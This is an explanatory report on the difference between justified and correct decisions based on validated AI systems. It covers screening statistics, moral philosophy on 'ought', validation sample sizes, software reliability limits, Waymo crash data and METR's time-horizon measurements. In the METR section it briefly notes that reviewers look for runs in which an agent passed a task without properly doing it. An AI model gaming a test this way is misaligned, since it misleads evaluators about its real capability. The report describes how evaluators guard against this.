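# Justified reliance on validated AI systems and the correctness of individual decisions

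## Justified decisions and correct decisions

Hospitals, banks, courts and welfare offices now make many decisions about people with the help of AI systems, which take in an image or a case file and return a diagnosis, a score or a recommendation. Staff can seldom check each answer themselves, so they rely on the system, meaning that they act on its output without independently establishing that the output is right. If anything entitles them to do this, it is usually validation. Someone tests the system on cases where the answer is already known or arrives later, and uses the results to estimate how well it performs a stated task in stated conditions.

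A decision based on a validated AI system is justified if the evidence available at the time adequately supported it, given what was at stake. It is correct if it matches the facts or the applicable standard, whether or not anyone could have known that at the time. Good evidence makes a correct decision more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and poorly supported decisions sometimes turn out to be correct.

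### The screening example

In a hypothetical example, 10,000 people come in for screening, and 200 of them have the disease. An AI system reads each person's scan and either flags or clears them. It flags 180 of the people with the disease and misses the other 20. It clears 9,310 of the 9,800 healthy people and wrongly flags the other 490.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 180 | 20 | 200 |
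| Healthy | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Two of the standard measures come from the rows of the table. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system detects: 180 of 200, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it clears: 9,310 of 9,800, or 95%. (The example treats these rates as exact, whereas a real study only estimates them.)

A patient who has a result needs the predictive values, which come from the columns of the table. Positive predictive value is the share of a system's positive outputs that are correct in a given population, and negative predictive value is the same share for negative outputs. Of the 670 flagged people, 180 are ill, so the positive predictive value is 26.9%. Of the 9,330 cleared people, 9,310 are healthy, so the negative predictive value is 99.79%, and a cleared person has a 0.21% chance of being ill. Someone who hears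 that the system "detects 90% of cases" may well conclude that a flagged person has a 90% chance of being ill. The actual chance is much lower because healthy people outnumber ill people 49 to 1, so the 5% of healthy people who are wrongly flagged outnumber the 90% of ill people who are correctly flagged.

Overall accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is a poor substitute for any of these. The system gets 9,490 of 10,000 answers right, or 94.9%, but a rule that cleared everyone without looking at the scans would get 98% right.

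Many systems return a probability instead of a yes or no. The usual measure for these systems is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated system gives a group of cases a 20% probability, about 20% of them turn out positive. If the screening system printed "27%" on every flag and "0.2%" on every clearance, it would be well calibrated for these 10,000 people. If it printed "90%" on every flag, it would be badly calibrated, even though it would sort people exactly as before. Calibration alone doesn't make a system useful. A system that told all 10,000 people that their risk was 2% would be perfectly calibrated, but it would help nobody because it wouldn't distinguish people at higher risk from people at lower risk.

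### Four combinations

Suppose the follow-up test is invasive, and no sensible clinician would order it for the one-in-467 risk that remains after a clearance. Sending each cleared person home is then a justified decision, though it is correct for 9,310 people and incorrect for 20.

Those 20 patients received the same answer as everyone else who was cleared, based on the same evidence, and nobody at the clinic had any information that set them apart. If that evidence was good enough to justify clearing the 9,310, it also justified clearing the 20. Denying this would mean claiming that the outcome changed how strong the evidence was beforehand. The first two combinations (justified and correct, justified and incorrect) can therefore differ only in a fact that no one could see at the time.

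The other two combinations occur when the decision is unjustified. Suppose a clinician dismisses every flag because the patients look well to him, and orders no follow-up tests. He is right about 490 of the 670 flagged people, and those dismissals are unjustified but correct. He is wrong about the other 180, and those dismissals are unjustified and incorrect. Although he is right 73% of the time, all his dismissals are unjustified because a 27% chance of a serious disease is far too large to ignore when a test could show whether the patient has it. Whether a decision is justified depends on the consequences of being wrong as well as the probability of being right.

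In *Living with Uncertainty*, Zimmerman describes a doctor who covers three drugs with a cloth, reaches underneath and gives her patient whichever one she touches. She may pick the best treatment by luck, but nobody would want her as a doctor.

Correct but unjustified answers are harder to spot in AI systems, because a model that is right by luck can still score well on a test. For example, a model that reads chest X-rays may learn to recognise which hospital an image came from. If one hospital treats sicker patients, the model will output "pneumonia" more often for its images. When a patient from that hospital does have pneumonia, the output is right, but the model has not found anything in the lungs. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, cite variation between sites in X-ray prediction as a known instance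 of this problem, along with artefacts that annotators leave in language data. They also explain why ordinary testing can miss it. If developers randomly split one dataset into training and test sets, both contain the same artefact, and the model scores well without having the competence that the score seems to show.

Mukundan and colleagues point out that an association of this kind can still support useful forecasts within a specified setting, and knowing the hospital of origin does help estimate how likely a patient is to be ill. But the association cannot support the claim that the model detected the disease in this patient's scan. Their hiring example has the same problem. A system predicts how long applicants will stay in a job, and an employer takes a low forecast as evidence that an applicant lacks diligence. The forecast may be accurate, but people also leave jobs because of working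 conditions or better offers, so it doesn't measure character. Whether a decision is justified has to be judged against the particular claim the decision-maker acted on.

### What "correct" can mean

So far, this report has called a decision correct when it matched the fact of whether the person had the disease. People also call a decision correct when it meets a legal or clinical standard, or when it leads to the best result. A single decision can be correct in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose the clinic's protocol sends every flagged person for the follow-up test. The flag is wrong about the health of the 490 healthy people, but referring them is correct by the clinic's standard because the protocol requires it. The referral may still not have been the best thing for them, since they went through an invasive test and had nothing wrong with them.

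For a diagnosis, the relevant sense of "correct" is that it matches the facts. Researchers usually establish the facts with a reference standard, an independent judgement that stands in for the truth. Mukundan and colleagues give the detection of diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, as a case where this works well. The condition has a clinical definition and visible signs, and researchers compared a system's readings of eye photographs with those of ophthalmologists. People who grade these photographs sometimes disagree, so the reference standard contains errors, but they are judging a real condition and can be right or wrong about it. The comparison does not show that patients do better when a clinic refers or treats them on the system's advice. Showing that decisions are correct in the sense of producing the best results requires a different kind of evidence.

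The correctness of a decision about benefits, by contrast, does not depend on a later outcome. An office that decides a disability claim applies rules to a claimant's circumstances. If she meets the conditions, granting the claim is correct, and it stays correct if she recovers sooner than expected. A mistake about her income or medical history can still come to light later, and a tribunal can rule that the office misread the law. But where the rule depends on a word like "severe" or "reasonable", there may be no standard for checking the decision beyond the considered judgement of whoever has the authority to apply the rule.

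Loan and bail decisions combine different meanings of "correct". A lender predicts whether an applicant will repay, which is a matter of fact. The decision to lend must also comply with the law, and for the lender's purposes it is correct if the loan brought a better return than the money would have brought elsewhere. In a bail hearing, the court typically applies a legal test of whether the defendant, if released, is too likely to miss the trial or commit an offence. Whether the defendant would do so is a matter of fact, but the test concerns the likelihood. If a released defendant disappears, that does not show that the court applied the test wrongly, because some defendants whose risk is low enough for release will still disappear.

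Loan and bail decisions often prevent the events that would show whether they were correct. A refused applicant gets no chance to repay or default, and a detained defendant gets no chance to miss his trial. Mukundan and colleagues make the same observation about hiring. Employers mainly see the performance of the people they hired, so a good record among past employees does not automatically support conclusions about the people they turned away. Similarly, if the screening clinic could follow up only the patients it had cleared, it would eventually discover its 20 misses but never learn that 490 of its 670 flags were false.

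Correctness in the sense of best results raises a further difficulty for every decision, because "best" is a comparison. Hajek notes in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* that a person performs only one of the available actions, so only that action has any consequences. Read literally, he says, it trivially has both the best and the worst consequences. A sensible reading compares its consequences with what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe for an individual. Group studies can help, since researchers can compare people treated under one policy with people treated under another. Mukundan and colleagues warn against skipping this step, because a system may predict outcomes accurately and still not improve them when an institution uses its scores to allocate opportunities.

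Finally, some decisions rest on a hidden quality such as diligence or potential, and for these the records may be unable to settle anything, however many of them there are. Mukundan and colleagues give a short proof. Let $o$ stand for everything on record, later outcomes included, and $z$ for the hidden quality. The records can at most reveal the distribution $p(o)$. Any account of how the hidden quality relates to the records, $q(z \mid o)$, then yields a complete model:

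$$p_q(o, z) = p(o)\,q(z \mid o)$$

Summing this over all values of $z$ gives exactly $p(o)$ for any choice of $q$. Two models can therefore disagree completely about who is diligent and still fit the records equally well. Similarly, 100 recorded cases in an epidemic fit 200 infections with half detected and 1,000 infections with a tenth detected equally well. More case counts of the same kind will not show which is right, but a survey that tests people at random might. Where nobody can obtain such new evidence, a reviewer cannot check whether a decision was correct and can examine only the decision-maker's grounds for it.

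### What one ought to do, given the facts or given the evidence

Philosophers have long debated the same gap as a question about what "right" and "ought" mean. Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, begins with a driver approaching a junction in the middle of the night. There are rarely other cars, but she might fail to see one, and a crash would probably kill someone. Mason asks whether it would be permissible for her to speed through when no car is in fact coming. Objectivists hold that the right action is the one that would in fact have the best consequences, so the empty road counts in her favour. Prospectivists hold that the right action is the one it would be rational to choose given the limits on what she can know, so it doesn't matter that the road is empty. Subjectivists go by what the person actually believes.

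Zimmerman separates the three positions with a doctor, Jill, and a patient, John, who has a skin complaint. Drug A would in fact be best for him, Jill believes that B would be, and the evidence available to her points to C, so each position selects a different drug. "Justified", in the sense used for the screening example, depends on the available evidence rather than on belief. A clinician who is convinced that a system is excellent is not justified in relying on it if she has a validation study in her inbox, still unread, that shows otherwise. Justification does not require perfect reasoning. Mason's standard is a reasonable agent, someone good enough at forming beliefs, estimating probabilities and seeing what matters in a situation, because full rationality would be too demanding for real people.

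Frank Jackson's 1991 drug case, which Mason quotes in full and which has a forerunner in Donald Regan's work, shows that a justified decision need not be a decent guess at the correct one. Jill must again choose among three drugs for John's minor complaint. This time she knows that drug A will relieve it without curing it completely. One of B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but she cannot tell which is which.

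Smith (2022), in *Moral Decision Guides*, puts figures on the options, which she takes from Zimmerman. Partial relief is worth 40, a complete cure 50, no treatment 0 and death −100. If Jill picks B, she has an even chance of 50 or −100, so the expected value (each outcome weighted by its probability) is

$$0.5 \times 50 + 0.5 \times (-100) = -25$$

The calculation gives the same result for C, and 40 for A. Jill should clearly prescribe A, even though she knows that either B or C would be better for John. If she wanted the greatest chance of choosing the best drug, she would have to prescribe B or C, and would have an even chance of killing him.

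The flagged patients in the screening example are in much the same position. It would be best for the 180 who are ill to start treatment today and for the 490 who are healthy to go home. The follow-up test delays treatment for the first group and puts the second through a procedure they do not need. The clinic could skip the follow-up if it knew which patients were ill, but it does not know, so it is right to order the test.

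Some objectivists maintain their view despite Jackson's case. Fred Feldman, as Mason reports, discusses a case with the same structure and holds that the right thing to do is still what is objectively best. The position goes back to G. E. Moore, and Broad (1914) already found it at first sight paradoxical that rightness should depend wholly on actual results. Graham has recently defended objectivism in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*. In his example, Chen can flip a light switch to help Gomez look for her wallet, but, contrary to all Chen's evidence, someone has wired the switch to a bomb that will kill twenty people. Graham's objectivist says that it would be wrong for Chen to flip the switch but that she would not be to blame for it. On this view people often do wrong blamelessly, for instance when they leave a cloakroom with a stranger's jacket that looks identical to their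 own. The objectivist also accepts that Chen would be blameworthy if she refused to flip the switch, since as far as she can tell she would be refusing a harmless favour.

That answer works for Chen, who does not know that she is doing wrong. Jill does know that drug A is not the best, so the objectivist needs something more. According to Smith, Graham answers that some wrongs are more serious than others. Killing John would be far worse than only partly curing him, so a conscientious doctor accepts the small wrong to avoid the risk of the large one. Graham adds that when people say Jill "ought" to prescribe A, they are using the "ought" of practical rationality, which concerns how anyone should pursue their goals, good or bad. Smith objects that objectivism bases its prescriptions on the actual facts and so gives no guidance about risk. She also argues that a doctor who cared nothing for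 morality still morally ought to give John the safe drug, which is hard to explain if the "ought" depends on the doctor's goals. Graham later tied the "ought" to the goals that the doctor ideally should have, but Smith replies that this ideal is itself a moral one.

Jackson argued that a moral theory has to guide action and that facts hidden from the agent cannot do so, but this argument is weaker than it looks. Graham compares the objectivist with a person who cares only about their own well-being and becomes convinced that well-being consists of pleasure. That is a theory about facts, yet the person can apply it using an ordinary method for choosing under uncertainty, and a conscientious person can do the same with an objective moral theory. Mason rejects objectivism but also doubts that the argument from guidance defeats it, because "do what a reasonable person would do" is of little use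 to someone who is not reasonable. Fox (2019), in *Revisiting the Argument from Action Guidance*, tries to rescue the argument with a much more modest premise, that a theory can at least sometimes guide someone correctly, and contends that objectivism rules out even this.

The objectivists' best support probably comes from how people respond to advice. If a colleague who knew that B was the cure told Jill that she ought to prescribe it, Jill would take this as the answer to the question she had been asking. She would hardly reply that, given her own evidence, the advice was false.

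Derek Parfit tried to resolve the dispute by saying that "ought" has several senses and that each side is right about one of them. *Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, reports that he distinguished acts that are wrong relative to the facts, to the evidence and to the agent's beliefs, and thought that people should use all of these senses. Zimmerman, Graham and Fox all object that a doctor who asks what she ought to do needs a single answer. If an adviser told her that she objectively ought to prescribe drug A, subjectively drug B and prospectively drug C, she would still not know which one to prescribe.

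That seems right about someone who is still deciding. Someone looking back on a decision is in a different position, and Mason's examples of everyday speech show why. Once Jill learns that blood type determines which drug is the cure, she can say that the right thing would have been to prescribe B, because she wants to do better next time. Her patient can say that she did the right thing in playing it safe, because he is judging her as a doctor. Both remarks are sensible, and they don't contradict each other. A clinic reviewing its 20 missed cases has reason to ask both what the right answer was and whether the staff acted well on the information they had.

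The dispute therefore affects what the clinic may say afterwards more than how it should act. Graham's objectivist and Mason would both have sent the 20 patients home. The objectivist can then tell the patients that the clinic wronged them but nobody is to blame, while on Mason's view nobody wronged them. Neither view settles who should pay for the harm.

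## What a validation study can show, and with how much data

A clinic knows its system's error rates only from a validation study, and the number of cases in that study limits what anyone can claim from it. A few hundred cases can give a useful estimate of how often common errors occur, but even millions may be too few for very rare failures.

### From a sample to a claim

Investigators first decide which patients the result should apply to and sample them, ideally at random or by taking everyone who attends over some period. They next establish the reference answer for each patient, preferably without seeing the system's output, because a doctor who has seen it may read the scan differently. They then run the system, count its errors separately for ill and healthy people, and calculate which true error rates are compatible with those counts.

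Suppose the screening system's 90% sensitivity came from a study of 100 ill patients, of whom it flagged 90. Another 100 patients might easily have given 87 or 93, so a range of true sensitivities could have produced this result. The standard exact method, named after Clopper and Pearson, finds the two ends of the range separately. The lower end $s_L$ is the sensitivity at which 90 or more detections would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end $s_U$ is the sensitivity at which 90 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time:

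$$\sum_{k=90}^{100}\binom{100}{k}s_L^{\,k}(1-s_L)^{100-k}=0.025, \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{90}\binom{100}{k}s_U^{\,k}(1-s_U)^{100-k}=0.025$$

The solutions are about 82% and 95%. Among the 200 ill people in every 10,000 screened, the system would miss about 35 if the lower figure is correct and about 10 if the upper one is, with 20 as the best single guess.

If the system misses 20 ill patients, the study's best estimate, a cleared patient has a one-in-467 chance of being ill. With 35 misses, the chance is about one in 267. If the clinic would still send cleared patients home at the higher risk, the study is large enough. Otherwise, it needs more data before it can justify the policy, even though the risk looks acceptable at the best estimate.

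The "95%" describes the method, not the probability that this particular interval contains the true rate. If many teams ran such studies and calculated their intervals this way, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

Adding patients narrows the interval slowly, because its width shrinks with the square root of their number. With 900 detections among 1,000 ill patients, the interval runs from about 88% to 92%, or 16 to 24 misses per 200 ill patients. Only 2% of people screened have the disease, so finding 1,000 ill patients by screening would mean testing about 50,000 people. Investigators can save money by taking known cases from hospital records, but those patients may be sicker than the ones a screening clinic sees, and their disease may be easier to spot.

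### When a test finds no failures

Suppose the system had instead flagged all 100 ill patients. It would be rash to conclude that it never misses anyone. If it misses each ill patient with probability $p$, it gets through $n$ patients without a miss with probability $(1-p)^n$. The usual upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

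When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the bound is about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A perfect score on 100 patients is compatible with a miss rate of up to 3%, or 6 of the clinic's 200 ill people.

The same formula tells a tester how many trials a claim requires. To show that a failure rate is below one in a million, a system needs about 3 million trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the tester must instead find the rate at which one failure or fewer would happen 5% of the time. Writing $\mu$ for the expected number of failures, $np$, the condition is

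$$e^{-\mu}(1+\mu)=0.05$$

which gives $\mu \approx 4.74$, so the claim now takes about 4.7 million trials. The tester should settle in advance how many failures to allow. Someone who keeps extending a test until the numbers come out right will pass bad systems more than 5% of the time.

To have a good chance of passing, a system must also be considerably more reliable than its developer claims. A system with a failure rate of one in a million has only a 5% chance of completing 3 million trials without a failure, and one that is ten times more reliable still has a 26% chance of failing at least once.

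Software can have a failure probability even though it doesn't wear out. Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that a program is either right or wrong on each input, and that the randomness comes from the world that supplies the inputs. A failure rate therefore depends on both the program and the conditions it runs in, which is why the formulas assume that the test cases are representative, meaning that each kind of case turns up in the test about as often as in real use.

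When that assumption fails, the error can be large. A system might always fail on a kind of case that makes up one in 100,000 of the cases it handles in use. If the testers leave out that kind of case, 3 million correct answers will seem to show a failure rate below one in a million, even though the real rate is at least ten times that. A change in the conditions of use after the test can have the same effect.

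The formulas also assume that the trials are independent. Suppose the 100 scans came from 20 patients, five scans each, and the system either detects a patient's disease in all five or misses it in all five. The study then contains only 20 independent trials, and the upper bound after a perfect score is about 14% instead of 3%.

### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Regulators have asked that civil transport aircraft suffer fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this isn't excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. But they also argue that nobody can demonstrate that complex software meets this requirement. By the rule of three, a demonstration would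 take 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

Even with many copies running at once, testing a very reliable system can take too long to be practical. Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for over a million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average, and testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

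Some systems can be tested faster than real time. If a program received one input a day and a computer could test each input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure would fall to 1.3 years. Flight control software already handles ten or more inputs a second, so this would save it no time, but it could save time for many medical and administrative systems. For example, a computer can read archived scans far faster than patients arrive. Even then, someone must determine whether each answer is right, as Butler and Finelli point out, so three million scans are of little use for testing without a trustworthy diagnosis for each.

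Another approach is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Littlewood and Strigini found that this brings diminishing returns, because frequent faults show up early and leave the rare ones behind. In one command and control system, the testing time needed to reach a given average time between failures was 22 times that average after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130. They also cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from one program's first repairs and estimated that it would take 340,000 years to find just the last fault that kept the program from meeting the aviation standard. Repairs can also introduce new faults, so trust in the repaired program has to be established again.

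Engineers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and let them vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, calculate that without independence the chance of failure in an hour, at one run per second, could be anything from zero to about one in a hundred. Showing by experiment that the versions almost never fail together would take as much testing as before. Littlewood and Strigini argue that shared failures should be expected even when the teams never meet, because some inputs are harder than others. A hospital that uses one AI system to check another should expect some shared failures too, because a faint tumour can be hard for both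 systems to detect.

Such reliability may still be attainable. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But people learned how reliable the switches were from years of operating many copies, and a regulator deciding whether to allow a new system has no such record. It is more practical to avoid needing extreme reliability from any one program. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 representative trials without a failure could support that figure, and separate safety mechanisms have to provide the rest of the protection.

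### What earlier evidence adds

Most people who test a system already know something about it. Its developers may have built similar ones before, or another hospital may have tried it. Bayesian statistics can include this evidence in a prior, a probability distribution that represents what someone believes about the error rate before the test. The test results are then used to update the prior.

For the screening system, a convenient prior treats earlier belief as though it came from an earlier study. Someone whose belief is worth $a$ detections and $b$ misses, and who then sees $d$ detections and $m$ misses, ends up with an expected sensitivity of

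$$\frac{a+d}{a+b+d+m}$$

A sceptic might start as if she had seen 70 detections in 100, and an enthusiast as if he had seen 98.

| Starting belief | After 90 of 100 | After 9,000 of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptic (70 of 100) | 80.0% | 89.8% |
| Enthusiast (98 of 100) | 94.0% | 90.1% |

After the small study, the sceptic expects 40 missed patients among the clinic's 200, and the enthusiast expects 12. After the large study, both expect about 20. With enough data the prior hardly matters, so people with very different opinions can agree on common error rates.

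Rare failures don't allow this, because nobody can collect enough data to outweigh the prior. Littlewood and Strigini work through the case of a program that has run for $t_0$ hours without failing. Their prior can be read as $a$ earlier failures in $b$ earlier hours, and the probability that the program survives another $t$ hours is then

$$\left(\frac{b+t_0}{b+t_0+t}\right)^a$$

If an observer initially treats all failure rates as equally likely ($a=1$, $b=0$), this becomes $t_0/(t_0+t)$. A program that has run for a thousand hours without a failure therefore has a 50% chance of running another thousand without one, and the same holds for any other length of time.

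Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is unrealistic, so they also ask what an observer would have to believe beforehand to reach a stronger conclusion. In one of their examples, a program has run for 1,000 hours without failure, and the observer wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of lasting a million. To do so, the observer must have given it a 46% chance before the test began. The test itself adds only four percentage points.

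Such a prior may be reasonable if it is well supported, but strong enough support is hard to find. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded on all $n$ of its previous projects. Starting from ignorance, the probability that it succeeds again is $(n+1)/(n+2)$, so ten successes out of ten leave a one-in-twelve chance that it fails on the next project. Even this assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and they know of no accepted way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. Combining a good record with a long test helps, but they judge that it still isn't enough to support a claim of extreme reliability. The Bayesian treatment does help a regulator question such a claim, because the developer has to state the prior and defend it.

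### Driverless cars, injuries and deaths

Showing that driverless cars are as safe as human drivers takes a lot of driving, because deaths per mile are rare even with human drivers. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as their benchmark. To show with 95% confidence that its cars did no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, running day and night at 25 miles per hour.

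Measuring the death rate takes much longer than putting a ceiling on it. Estimating a rate to within 20% requires about $(1.96/0.2)^2 = 96$ events. At the human rate, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are some 70 times more common, so a few million miles without one could show that a fleet met the human injury rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving alone before release.

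Waymo, which runs commercial robotaxis in several American cities, has since reported driving 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It compares its crashes with police-reported crashes by human drivers in the same areas, giving more weight to the places where its cars drive most.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
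| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

These figures count every crash in which a Waymo car hit something or was hit, whoever was at fault. The percentages imply about 3 crashes with serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Although 3 is a small count, chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference, because the upper end of an exact 95% interval for that count is about 9, less than a sixth of 58.

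An unfair comparison could exaggerate Waymo's safety advantage. Waymo raises the human injury crash rate because an estimated 32% of these crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The choice of benchmark also matters considerably. San Francisco's human rate is more than three times that of Phoenix, and judging Waymo's San Francisco cars by the Phoenix rate would reduce their advantage from 90% to about 66%. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, warns against comparing low-risk driving with averages that include high-risk conditions, and adds that a good overall rate can hide a transfer of risk from some people to others. Waymo's breakdown shows no sign of a transfer to people outside cars. Its cars had 7 injury crashes involving pedestrians, compared with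 the 93 expected from the benchmark, and 9 involving cyclists, compared with 65.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, also compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with human driving in the same places and years. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to the company's own figure. The difference in the overall crash rate varied by city, from 76% lower for Waymo in Phoenix to 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute relied on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily, and other companies don't publish enough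 data to calculate a comparable rate.

These data strongly support the claim that Waymo's fleet has been involved in far fewer injury crashes per mile than average human traffic on similar city streets. They don't show that its crash rate is lower than that of sober, attentive drivers, because the benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and nobody records how many miles those people drive. Waymo also pools results from many software versions, so the rate describes its past fleet better than its latest release.

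There is much less evidence about deaths. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result, and it reports deaths only in combination with serious injuries. At the 2013 national rate, there would be about three deaths in 271 million miles. Any fatal crashes in Waymo's count must be among its three or so most serious ones, so its death rate could be much lower than the national average or close to it. There has been at least one death. A news report, *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026), describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another car hit him.

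Waymo's car may have done nothing wrong in that crash, but an analysis that ignores fault has to include it. With one death, the required distance rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million. This figure is rough because the national rate includes motorways and motorcycles, and a proper comparison would use local roads. Waymo's cars may well reduce deaths, given how few serious crashes they have, but the death counts don't yet establish this.

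### Errors in the reference answers

Even counting crashes required judgement, because companies must report minor contacts that an ordinary driver would never mention to the police. The IIHS researchers reviewed 736 reports about automated vehicles from various companies and judged that only 22% described something a reasonable person would have reported. A stricter or looser standard would have changed the crash rate, and confidence intervals do not account for this.

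In medicine, such errors can distort the results badly, especially when the disease is rare. Suppose investigators test the screening system on 10,000 people. Their reference standard identifies all 200 ill people but wrongly labels 1% of the healthy ones as ill, which adds 98 healthy people to the "ill" group. The system correctly clears about 93 of them, but each counts as a miss. Measured sensitivity falls to about 185 out of 298, or 62%, though the system still detects 90% of the people who are really ill.

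Errors in the reference answers can also make a system look more accurate than it is. If the doctors who set those answers overlook the same faint signs as the system, the study will record the affected patients as healthy and correctly cleared. Suppose the system detects 90 of the 100 patients the doctors recognised, and both miss another 10. The measured sensitivity is 90%, but the real sensitivity is 90 out of 110, or 82%. The risk is greater when developers trained the system on the same doctors' readings. A bigger study with the same reference standard would narrow the confidence interval but would not correct this error.

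Errors in checking answers especially affect claims about rare failures. If the checkers miss half of all failures, 3 million trials with no recorded failure support an upper bound of two failures per million trials, rather than one. If they wrongly record even a few failures, a system that meets the standard will appear to fail it.

### Using the same test repeatedly

The formulas apply to a system that somebody chose before seeing the results, but developers usually try many versions and keep the one that scores best. Suppose they test 20 versions on the same 100 ill patients, and every version has a true sensitivity of 90%. If the versions make their errors independently, there is about a 70% chance that at least one will detect 95 or more of the patients. The developers would then report a sensitivity of at least 95%, and the clinic would expect at most 10 missed patients when it should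 expect 20. Real versions of a system tend to make similar errors, which reduces the exaggeration but doesn't remove it.

Repairs create the same problem more obviously. If developers study the ten patients that the system missed, adjust it until it flags them and then run the same test again, the new score is little evidence of how well the system works on other patients. Developers can avoid this by keeping a separate set of cases that they don't use until the final test. This protection gradually weakens when many developers use the same test for years, even if each uses it only once, because they all learn from the published scores which approaches do well on it.

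METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, follows this practice. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR's staff set up and adjust each agent on a small group of development tasks before running it on a larger, separate test set. They also look for runs in which an agent passed without properly doing the task, and human reviewers rescore those runs.

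### Thin evidence at the top of a test

METR's results also show what happens when a system becomes too capable for the test. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the agent takes. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and records how long they take when they succeed. It then runs each agent six times on every task, fits a curve relating success to task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

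The crossing point is easy to locate when an agent completes nearly all the short tasks and few of the long ones. If the agent also completes many of the longest tasks, there is little data to fix the upper part of the curve. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours. The same day, it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

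A few long tasks give only a rough estimate of an agent's success rate. If an agent completed three of five tasks of a certain length, the exact 95% interval for its success rate would run from about 15% to 95%. Running each task six times wouldn't provide thirty independent results. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

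The human times are uncertain as well. METR lacks reliable times for some tasks and uses expert estimates or times from quality checks instead. It also thinks its times are probably too long for someone who already knows the project, since the people it hires start with little background. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, partly because a few broken tasks could distort the estimate and partly because the estimate would require many more tasks.

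The estimate for Mythos Preview can therefore support the claim that the model handles much longer software tasks than its predecessors. It is too imprecise for a close comparison with another model that also scores above 16 hours, and it provides little information about how often the model fails on work it usually gets right. Better estimates would require more long tasks, and a skilled professional would have to spend a working week on each new 40-hour task just to establish how long it takes.

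## Whether test results carry over to real use

A validation study describes the cases it examined. For an institution to rely on the result elsewhere, the system's output has to measure what people take it to measure, the study has to support the claimed relationship, and the result has to extend to the people, place and time in which the institution uses the system. Mukundan and colleagues call these construct validity, internal validity and external validity. Researchers usually reserve "internal validity" for claims about cause and effect, but Mukundan and colleagues apply it to any relationship or interpretation asserted about the cases studied.

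In the hiring example, managers read a forecast of early departure as a sign of poor diligence, and the employer also wants to reject low scorers automatically. The system accurately forecast which past employees would stay for a year. Suppose that 60 of 100 low-scoring employees left within the year: 30 for better pay, 20 because their shifts clashed with childcare, and 10 because the employer dismissed them for poor work. The forecast of departure was right for all 60, but the judgment that they lacked diligence has some support for at most the 10 who were dismissed, and a bad manager may explain even those dismissals.

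The employer might reply that graduates of certain universities score highly and also get better performance ratings, but this association doesn't show that they are more diligent. The degree and the ratings may both reflect earlier advantages and access to better assignments. The forecasts may also be inaccurate for applicants unlike the employer's past hires. Even if the forecasts were accurate for everyone, automatic rejection might not improve recruitment, because some of the best workers may be among the most likely to leave.

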